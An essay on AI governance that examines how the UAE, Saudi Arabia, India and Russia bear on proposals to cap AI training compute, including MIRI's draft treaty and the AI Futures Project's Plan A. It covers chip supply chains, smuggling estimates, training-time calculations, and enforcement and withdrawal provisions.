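# The Gulf states, India and Russia in plans to limit AI computing power

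## Why limits on AI computing depend on states beyond the United States and China

In AI policy, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built mainly for this work. Several published plans for avoiding dangerous AI would limit who may hold these chips or what the holders may do with them. Most of the plans start from a deal between the United States and China, which together have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. A deal between those two would leave out states that already own chips, states that could buy them, and states that might let foreign developers do training that the developers' own governments forbid. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia are four such states, and they differ widely in how much hardware they have and in who could take it away.

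Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers using large amounts of data. A training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. This is why the plans target training. Once a model exists, it can be copied anywhere and run on any modest cluster.

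The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to limit chips rather than data or algorithms: frontier training requires compute, large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply the hardware, inspectors can count it, and few companies have much of it. Ideas have none of these properties, and know-how reached China despite the export controls. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched it.

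### The companies and governments behind the chips

Chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provided over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data underlies many of the public figures on AI hardware. TSMC manufactures these chips, mostly in Taiwan, as well as those of Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

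Four governments can each cut off the supply of AI chips at some stage of production: the United States through Nvidia and Micron, Taiwan through TSMC, South Korea through its two memory makers, and the Netherlands through ASML. China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia are not among them. A newcomer would struggle to get around these four governments. Epoch AI found that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, and a similar share of the packaging that joins memory to processor.

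The one partial exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate supply chain to make its chips because US controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. So for now, a state that the United States refuses to supply has no alternative supplier of comparable size.

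Barnett judges that tracking newly produced chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. The US controls on China show how hard it is to control chips after sale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.) Some of this diversion, the passing of chips to users the exporting state has not approved, ran through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

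### How few chips it takes

If only the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, they would gain limited time. In MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

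Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The time a state outside the agreement, a non-party, would need for a run of that size is the FLOP in the run divided by the product of the number of chips, their speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The table uses 50 percent for that share, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. It includes batches of 35,000 chips because US licences for chips in the Gulf have come in that size. The GB300 is a later Nvidia chip. In its data on GPU clusters, Epoch AI counts 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips as 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each.

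| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 35,000 H100s | 35,000 | 16 hours | 67 days |
| 35,000 GB300s | about 87,500 | 6.4 hours | 27 days |

These times are rough, and probably too long for a capable team. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's speed, so a developer who trained in 8-bit numbers might need only half as long. Almost any government could also afford 1,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues price 16 of them at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million, not including buildings and power.

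The latest published estimates of training compute for models near the frontier are from 2025. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so a state with 1,000 H100s could repeat either run in three to four months. Both models are free to download, however, so a state that broke the limit to repeat these runs would only make something already available. Estimates for the strongest current systems are scarcer because their developers disclose less and less, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes, but Barnett's chip counts allow a guess. If 10,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for three months at the same 50 percent utilization, they would perform between 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table's last column represents runs of about that size.

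How much a state outside the agreement matters therefore depends on what the agreement has to prevent. A thousand chips outside its control are enough to defeat a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. If the aim is to stop anyone from matching today's frontier, the concern is the much smaller number of states with tens of thousands of chips in one place.

More states would come to matter over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates, or in about thirteen months at the fastest. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into such algorithms, but that restriction would also have to hold in every state where a good researcher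 might go to work.

### Where the chips are, and who controls them

Using customs records and Chinese production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. All other states share the remaining 18 percent or so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total in May at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so those states would have about 3.6 million.

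The total is uncertain, so the shares are a better guide than the absolute numbers. Liang (2026), reporting in the trade paper Digitimes on Epoch's July count of the largest data centres, puts just over 60 sites at 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of deployed compute. This implies a different total, about 44 million. Part of the difference may come from sites in the count that were still under construction.

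People often cite a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, for the computing power of individual states other than the United States and China. It credits the Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million and India with 1.2 million. The Emirati figure alone is larger than Epoch's total for the whole world a year later, because the ranking uses Epoch's data but counts planned sites as if they existed. A campus in Abu Dhabi due in 2030 supplies 20 million of the Emirates' total, and an earlier phase of the same campus appears to be counted twice. The ranking also places China below India and outside the top six. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use Epoch's data, warn that its figures for China are lower bounds.

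The table gives those totals for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India without the planned sites, which brings them closer to the amount of real hardware. The figures date from 2025 and may still include smaller unbuilt projects. Shipments since then will have raised the true amounts.

| State | Installed capacity | Largest planned sites, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of world compute since 2022 | Several of 1 million to 20 million |
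| China | About 10%, including its own chips | Little public information |
| United Arab Emirates | At most about 0.6 million H100-equivalents (2025) | Abu Dhabi campus: 2.5 million by 2029, 20 million by 2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | Around 0.1 million (2025) | DataVolt at Neom: 5.1 million by 2031; Humain: 1.5 million by 2030 |
| India | Around 0.1 million (2025) | Reliance at Jamnagar: 1.1 million by 2027 |
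| Russia | No comparable estimate; outside TRG's first six even with plans counted | No comparable estimate |

Plans like these are weak evidence of how much computing power will be available. Epoch AI calls its figures for the Gulf sites very rough because it estimates them from the stated power supply and completion year. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an index run by an investment firm, tracked about 2 million chips of the GB200 and GB300 generation in June 2026 and found that under 5 percent were in operation and roughly 80 percent existed only as announcements. Even after allowing for this, the remaining capacity is large enough to matter. If a government could gather even 100,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and 10^26 in about 23 days.

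A chip's location is weak evidence of who controls it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what happens on a state's territory from what firms headquartered there do, and warns that neither establishes government control. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and some of that is outside the United States. Customers also rent many clusters remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, so a cluster's location and owner may not show who uses it.

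The Abu Dhabi campus shows that a state can host computing power without fully controlling it. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus on Emirati soil, but American companies are to help operate it and use much of its capacity. A host government can always send police to the building, which gives it some power in a crisis, but it cannot make the next generation of chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the Gulf to become a possible third centre of world compute, commercially and technically aligned with American firms. Sovereign compute, meaning capacity that a state owns or can direct without another state's permission, is much smaller than the planned totals in the table, and most states have no published figure for it.

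### Swing actors, and what to ask about them

A swing actor is a state outside the US–China pair whose choice to join a compute regime, stay out of it or host others could decide whether the regime works. The term adapts the older phrase "swing states", which Egan uses for countries that Washington should draw closer with chips and partnerships. Her six priority countries include the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India. Her purpose differs from MIRI's. She wants to keep advanced compute from China and keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, but neither aim limits what an approved user may train. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could shut out every Chinese customer and still run a 10^26 FLOP training job for an American one. A state could also sign a cap on training and go on renting chips to Chinese firms for permitted work. Compliance with export rules is therefore weak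 evidence of how a state would behave under a training limit.

To assess any such state's role, it helps to ask what hardware it has, who can cut off its supply, and what it would gain by joining the limits or staying out.

Hardware means the installed chips that the government could bring together, measured against the limit in force. Ten thousand chips scattered among universities and banks would be harder to bring together than the same number in a single data hall.

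Cutting off a state's chip supply works slowly. Epoch AI found that developers keep using leading chips to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after the chips' release, so a state that has just filled a data centre could withstand an embargo for some time. Barnett worries that governments that expect a ban will stockpile chips for this purpose. The threat of a cut-off also has little force against a state that already cannot buy American chips, which is part of why Russia is a hard case.

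Scher and colleagues propose to attract states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and to use sanctions if needed. They expect nearly all states to join once the United States and China lead, and they expect governments to come to share their view of the danger. A state that does not share that view will weigh only the access and the sanctions when deciding whether to join.

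The gains from staying out are the hardest to estimate. A state that stayed out could become a haven, selling compute to foreign developers for training that the regime bans elsewhere. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, models this trade for 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware is most of the cost and sells at a world price. Modest doubts about a host's regulation, finance or political alignment are enough to cancel the benefit of cheap electricity. On those numbers, few states would get rich as havens. But the model describes a market in which buyers can train at home. Under a ban they could not, and a developer with nowhere else to go might pay much more than 20 percent extra.

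## How MIRI's draft agreement would bring in other states

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a treaty text of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* presents the text as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, for other nations to join later, so a third state would have to decide whether to accept rules that those two had written.

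### The limits and who administers them

Article IV regulates training runs by size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, and may use only methods from an approved list. The developer also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, although the Technical Body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The cap for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and nobody can take back the ones that the public has downloaded.

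Under Article V, any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. They calculate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers, would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. (The four years in the earlier table assume 16-bit numbers.)

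The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, begins with two members, the United States and China. It can act only when both agree, and each can veto decisions of the Technical Body. The Council sets the budget, appoints the Technical Body's director and approves challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice. The United States and China can each block inspections of their own sites, while any other party can only object to particular inspectors. The Council can also amend the treaty, and amendments take effect as soon as its members agree. Other parties may submit recommendations, attend a review conference every three years and, if the Council selects them, sit in on its debates.

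Scher and colleagues expect that powerful states, or states with specific leverage over AI development, may get seats, but leave the choice of states to negotiation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far more generous. Five of its council's 15 seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Russia, and the other parties elect states to the remaining ten. Each member has one vote, and most decisions take a simple majority. Scher and colleagues' November draft has no such arrangement, because a smaller council can change the rules faster as the technology moves. That reason is sensible, but a vote would have been easy to offer a government that resents taking orders from Washington or Beijing.

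The terms would apply even to fairly small projects. An Indian university that trained a model for ten days on 16 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP, so it would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector before it began. The United States now licenses chips to the Gulf on conditions meant to keep Chinese companies away from them, but the draft would send Chinese inspectors into the buildings that house them. China could also buy Nvidia's best chips, because the draft presumes approval for sales between parties. The draft would limit what anyone may train, including American companies, rather than keep chips from China.

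### What a state would gain by joining

The draft and a separate MIRI post on non-parties together set out how a state's position would differ inside and outside the agreement.

| | Party | Non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Buying chipmaking equipment | Only if the whole Council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Buying other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with authorisation |
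| Renting chips in a member state | Yes, under monitoring | Yes, under monitoring, unless the coalition bans it |
| Selling AI services to members | Yes | Members may ban imports |
| Paying for the Technical Body | Council members pay the regular budget | No contribution |
| Changing the rules | Council members only | No say |

The main reward for joining is permission to keep using AI chips under supervision. In its post on non-parties, MIRI adds access to the coalition's own clusters for socially useful work, technical help for poorer countries, and cost-sharing by richer ones. MIRI expects the founding members to bear the high early cost of monitoring, when few states have joined and many still have to be watched.

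This is a good offer for a state with no AI chips, which would get computing power at little expense and give up only training that it could not have afforded. The offer is weaker for a state that already has chips or contracts to buy them, since much of its reward would be keeping what it has, under new supervision.

A state that joined would also give up most control over its own computing power. Article VIII restricts research into better chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips, and Article VI lets the Council cap the world's annual chip production. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the Council's consent even when the buyer is a party to the agreement, because Scher and colleagues fear that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Article VII allows mechanisms that would let the Council switch chips off remotely.

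### What a state would lose by staying out

The main penalty for staying out of the agreement is being denied chips, which is serious because the supply chain depends on only a few companies. MIRI argues that a non-party without large numbers of chips could not train a frontier model in reasonable time or run existing models at a competitive cost. Any chips it already had would wear out or become outdated.

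A less prominent clause, which might hurt non-parties more, requires authorisation for selling them any "advanced" chip, whether or not it is an AI chip. The draft defines "advanced" as made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in current phones and laptops. It does not say that the coalition would refuse such sales, but the power to refuse them would give the coalition leverage over a country's whole electronics trade.

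The draft would still let companies in non-party states rent chips in member states for permitted work, so they could enjoy much of what membership offers without their governments admitting inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could ban such rentals, and even access to AI models over the internet. But a ban on rentals would give non-parties more reason to smuggle chips. Barnett recommends remote access as the main way to spread the benefits of AI hardware because it keeps the chips in a small number of buildings that governments can track.

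MIRI also proposes penalizing non-parties with import bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials and other inputs, and general trade sanctions. These penalties work only if all the large markets take part. If China kept buying from a holdout that the United States had sanctioned, or the reverse, the holdout would lose one customer but gain the other country's support.

### Force and withdrawal

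Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Except in emergencies, the party should first use trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not annex territory or use the action to change the regime. The Council reviews the action afterwards, so a party need not wait for permission. The other parties agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but states outside the agreement have not agreed to this.

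The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation, for example with a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, is trying to build superintelligence. A state could therefore become a target even if it had no such aim.

Treaties usually leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues state theirs because they think clarity makes deterrence work better. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), built a bomb and kept it despite heavy sanctions. Russia and India also have nuclear weapons, so a threat to destroy their data centres would be much harder to believe than a threat against a Gulf state. Force would probably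 be unnecessary in the Gulf while American companies help to run the largest sites.

Article XV allows a state to withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year, the state must hand over or permanently disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with any advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. A state with a few racks of chips might readily accept these terms, but signing would be close to irrevocable for one that had spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres.

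Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. One would move important AI infrastructure into third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. A Gulf state might then offer to serve the coalition as a custodian, a role that the draft does not include.

The notice period for withdrawal depends on which states stay outside the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements should end, assumes that the NATO states and China sign while some other states, with less but still significant ability to develop frontier AI, do not. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Russia are all outside NATO, so all four could be among the non-signatories. In Finke's scenario, one non-signatory obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data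 centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice to let signatories leave and resume development before the non-signatory caught up.

Finke wants the notice period for withdrawal to be short enough for members to respond to a state outside the agreement. For Scher and colleagues, the danger is a member that leaves, and a year's notice gives the coalition time to remove that member's chips. Their lower training limit also makes Finke's calculation less useful. Finke assumes that the outside state needs a very large new data centre, but a thousand H100s in an existing building could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks. No practical notice period would let members leave, rebuild and catch up in that time.

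Finke would include no withdrawal clause if every capable state joined. Even without a clause, a holdout may weaken the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify withdrawal, and Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories is a likely example.

### How non-parties could undermine a halt

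In its post on non-parties, MIRI acknowledges that a member state might secretly move its research to a country without inspectors. Article VIII of the draft addresses this by forbidding parties to fund, host, supervise, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, including through remote work. Whistleblowers and national intelligence services would have to find the violations. The draft encourages parties to gather intelligence on AI activities in non-parties but does not require it. The rule would probably stop an ordinary company, which has bank accounts and employees at home, but would be less effective against a government that had decided to cheat.

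Individual researchers might also move to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work, so a few dozen emigrants could matter a great deal. MIRI would discourage travel to these states, threaten researchers with arrest if they do banned work abroad, and pay for safer jobs at home. There is a good precedent for funding safer jobs. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. But employers will pay much more for an AI researcher in 2026 than they would have paid for a Soviet physicist in 1994, and a rich haven could outbid any stipend. The threat of arrest would deter only researchers who hope to travel or return home.

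The cost of monitoring is a smaller difficulty. Even harmless non-parties need monitoring, and small countries may hesitate to join if they must share the cost. The draft addresses this by having the Council's members pay the Technical Body's regular budget.

Companies in non-member states could outcompete those in member states because they would not have to pay for inspections and could sell more capable models. The disadvantaged companies would then lobby against membership. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-member states. This would protect their companies at home but not in third countries, and it would do little against a model that its developer gave away. MIRI points out that a more capable model from a non-member state would make even running AI systems more dangerous, and a ban on training cannot undo that.

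The hardest case is a state that stays outside the agreement and continues AI research. MIRI relies on a non-party's stock of useful chips shrinking as they age, but better algorithms would reduce the computing power it needs. At the slowest rate that Barnett cites, a threefold reduction each year, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall about seventyfold in 3.9 years, the median time for which developers keep using leading chips for frontier training. A holdout could lose most of its chips over that period and still be able to train better models than at the start. This calculation somewhat overstates the risk, because the historical rate reflects the work of thousands of researchers with plenty of chips for experiments. One isolated state would progress more slowly, and MIRI expects that it would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage. The time needed would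 depend largely on whether researchers emigrated there.

MIRI also worries that a state might suddenly race to build advanced AI, believing it can finish before others stop it. If the others doubt they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and race too. The draft responds with the escalating enforcement measures in Article XII, which again raise the difficulty of enforcing the agreement against nuclear-armed states.

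### Would nearly all states join?

Scher and colleagues expect that "nearly all other states" would probably join because of the two powers' influence, the rewards and penalties above, and governments' growing understanding of the danger.

There is some basis for expecting other states to join. A swing actor's bargaining power today comes largely from the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States offers chips partly to keep buyers from turning to Huawei, and a disappointed buyer can threaten to do so. If Washington and Beijing enforced the same rules, that threat would be empty. MIRI also observes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Even an unequal treaty can attract almost every state. The NPT has 191 parties, although it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft would be fairer in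 this respect, since its training ban applies equally to the Council's members.

MIRI's draft aims for at least as much participation as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has, which would still allow some important absences. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT. In their notes on Article III, Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council and other states with large economic and military resources will join only if membership serves their own interests. This group includes Russia, as a permanent member, and India by any reasonable reading. The Gulf monarchies could argue that they belong to it too.

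MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues from history that rivals can put their interests aside. It compares the agreement with wartime alliances, including the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany and the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists when Japan invaded. In each case, a common and urgent threat outweighed an old quarrel. The essay concedes that superintelligence is less visible than an invading army, is not an external enemy in the same way, and may be impossible to defeat. It is also mainly about the United States and China, for which the comparison is reasonable.

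The comparison is less encouraging about third states. Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey stayed out of the Second World War for all or nearly all of it, and Sweden sold iron ore to Germany. Even in the world the essay calls plausible, states and powerful companies range from supportive to openly hostile, and some of them cannot be deterred. If the coalition begins that way, it will face several capable opponents in its first years.

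*The Closing Window*, a later paper by Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, says that a regime could plausibly grow from a US–China agreement today because each power could bring in its allies. This would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, leaving more governments to satisfy, or if the world became more multipolar, with fewer states clearly aligned with either power. Barnett classes such geopolitical changes as difficult to reverse.

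Some states already fit the description in the second development. India buys American technology and Russian oil and follows neither Washington nor Beijing. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia rely on the United States for chips and security while trading heavily with China. These states may be better described as ones that nobody could bring in as allies than as allies that might one day leave. They would join only if they wanted to or feared the consequences of refusing.

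"Nearly all" is the wrong measure, because most states have no significant AI hardware and their signatures would constrain very little. A coalition of 185 states that lacked India, Russia and the Gulf states would meet the claim as written but might fail at its purpose. Barnett thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could manage a small number of non-complying states, but that enough untracked hardware in their hands could defeat the whole effort. One percent of the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, gathered in one place, could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 16 hours. MIRI seems to recognise this problem when it calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join.

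### How far the United States and China are leading

Appendix C of the draft describes a path to the agreement that Scher and colleagues offer as a hypothetical, not a recommendation. The two powers would begin with a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, such as first use of AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. They would also start to track chips and talk with other interested governments. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials, confidentially disclose their data centres and advanced systems each year, and give advance notice of large training runs. Other nations could begin to disclose their data centres voluntarily, in formats the two powers had already tested. The training ban would be negotiated in a third stage, and the treaty would follow in a fourth.

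For now, Appendix B suggests hotlines between the two governments and a survey of where the world's AI chips are. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and their supply chains within a small group of countries, and asking countries with sizable AI capabilities to share the locations of their large data centres. American chip exports to the Gulf already go against part of this advice.

Events in 2026 fit the earliest parts of the path. At a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough. The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase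 in their statements does not refer to the systems that MIRI wants to ban. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the summit and Trump resisted curbs.

Trump and Xi repeated their disagreement when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

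The incident channel resembles the hotlines in Appendix B, and the military understanding is the kind of promise that Appendix C puts in its first stage. Neither would limit training runs or require chip inspections. The American government would have to lead the coalition, but its president opposes regulation in principle, so the UAE or India would have no agreement to sign even if they were ready to join. Barnett points out that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. The later the two powers begin, the more chips they will have to find and owners they will have to persuade.

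## How AI 2040's Plan A treats third countries

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Six people wrote it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It is a year-by-year story from the present to 2040, with supplements on technical questions. It follows the group's *AI 2027* (2025), in which a race to superintelligence ended in human extinction or in a few people's permanent hold on power. Plan A, the course *AI 2040* recommends, would slow AI development for about a decade, whereas MIRI would halt it. Under Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

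The six offer the story as a recommendation but don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the six give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests. The plan should therefore work even if third countries are selfish.

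### The deal between the two powers

In the story, an American president proposes the deal at the end of the 2020s, once AI has become alarming enough. China accepts, partly because it is behind and would benefit from enforced parity with the United States. Both governments declare where their chips are, and the world stops all new training for a time while existing models keep running. Chipmakers may then sell only to licensed customers. Existing chips move into licensed data centres, where each government can send auditors to check on the other. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* places these events in the chapters for 2029 to 2031.

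Training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Companies must publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models, but they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI ability until the mid-2030s and then pause at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level help researchers work out how to make superintelligence safe.

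Like MIRI's draft, these terms would limit training without denying China chips. Chinese companies could keep building data centres as long as inspectors had access to them.

### What other countries would receive

AI 2040 calls the group of governments in the deal the Consortium. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it would begin with the two powers and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. In Alexander's account, other countries join "at some point", as observers with barely a vote. They agree to follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth AI creates. He adds that their membership isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

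Neither Kokotajlo's introduction nor *A short summary of AI 2040*, which quotes several passages of the scenario, gives the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India or Russia a part in the deal. The third countries with a role are Taiwan, as the home of TSMC, and Canada and Mongolia, as hosts for data centres. Under Kokotajlo's criteria, entry for the two Gulf states, India and Russia would depend on what counts as a major AI programme, because none of them controls a part of the chip supply chain. The Emirates might qualify because of the Abu Dhabi campus. Russia probably wouldn't, although it is one of the likelier places for a banned project.

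Votes in the Consortium follow no fixed rule. In the scenario, the world bans training practices that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe. For example, in 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators do not. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

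MIRI's draft at least states that only Council members vote. Under Plan A, a third country's influence would depend on its bargaining power, which could come from money, many chips or nuclear weapons. It might have more influence than a non-member would under MIRI's draft. Russia could get a hearing because of its nuclear weapons, but not because of its data centres.

Published research is probably the most valuable thing Plan A offers a country like India. Leading companies now keep their best methods secret, and Kokotajlo wants them published so that other countries can catch up with the frontier. An Indian company could then read how the strongest models work and, with licensed chips, train its own up to the plan's ceiling.

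AI 2040 advises against releasing frontier weights, partly to limit what countries can do with them. India could then use a foreign frontier model only through the company that ran it, and that company's government could order the company to cut India off. According to Alexander, the observer countries would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely.

A government that refused to join would presumably get no new chips, since manufacturers could sell only to licence holders. It could keep the chips it had and read the published research for free. MIRI's draft would restrict such research, so such a government would learn much more under Plan A than under MIRI's draft.

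### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A allows the world's stock of chips to keep growing, which creates a danger if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo says that a race resumed after some years might use ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He therefore wants the deal's collapse to trigger the destruction of every data centre built under it.

AI 2040's solution is for China and the United States to build their new data centres in countries where the other could easily intervene, which Buteau dates to 2034 in the story. China's go to Canada and America's to Mongolia. If the deal ended, the United States and Canada would move to take over the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own hardware before they could use it. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Neither power would need to attack the other's home territory, so intervening ought to carry less risk of a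 general war than bombing data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It resembles an earlier proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it. The AI Futures Project promised to add a citation after one of that proposal's originators complained. Plan A adds the owner's consent, since the owner deliberately puts its hardware where the rival can reach it.

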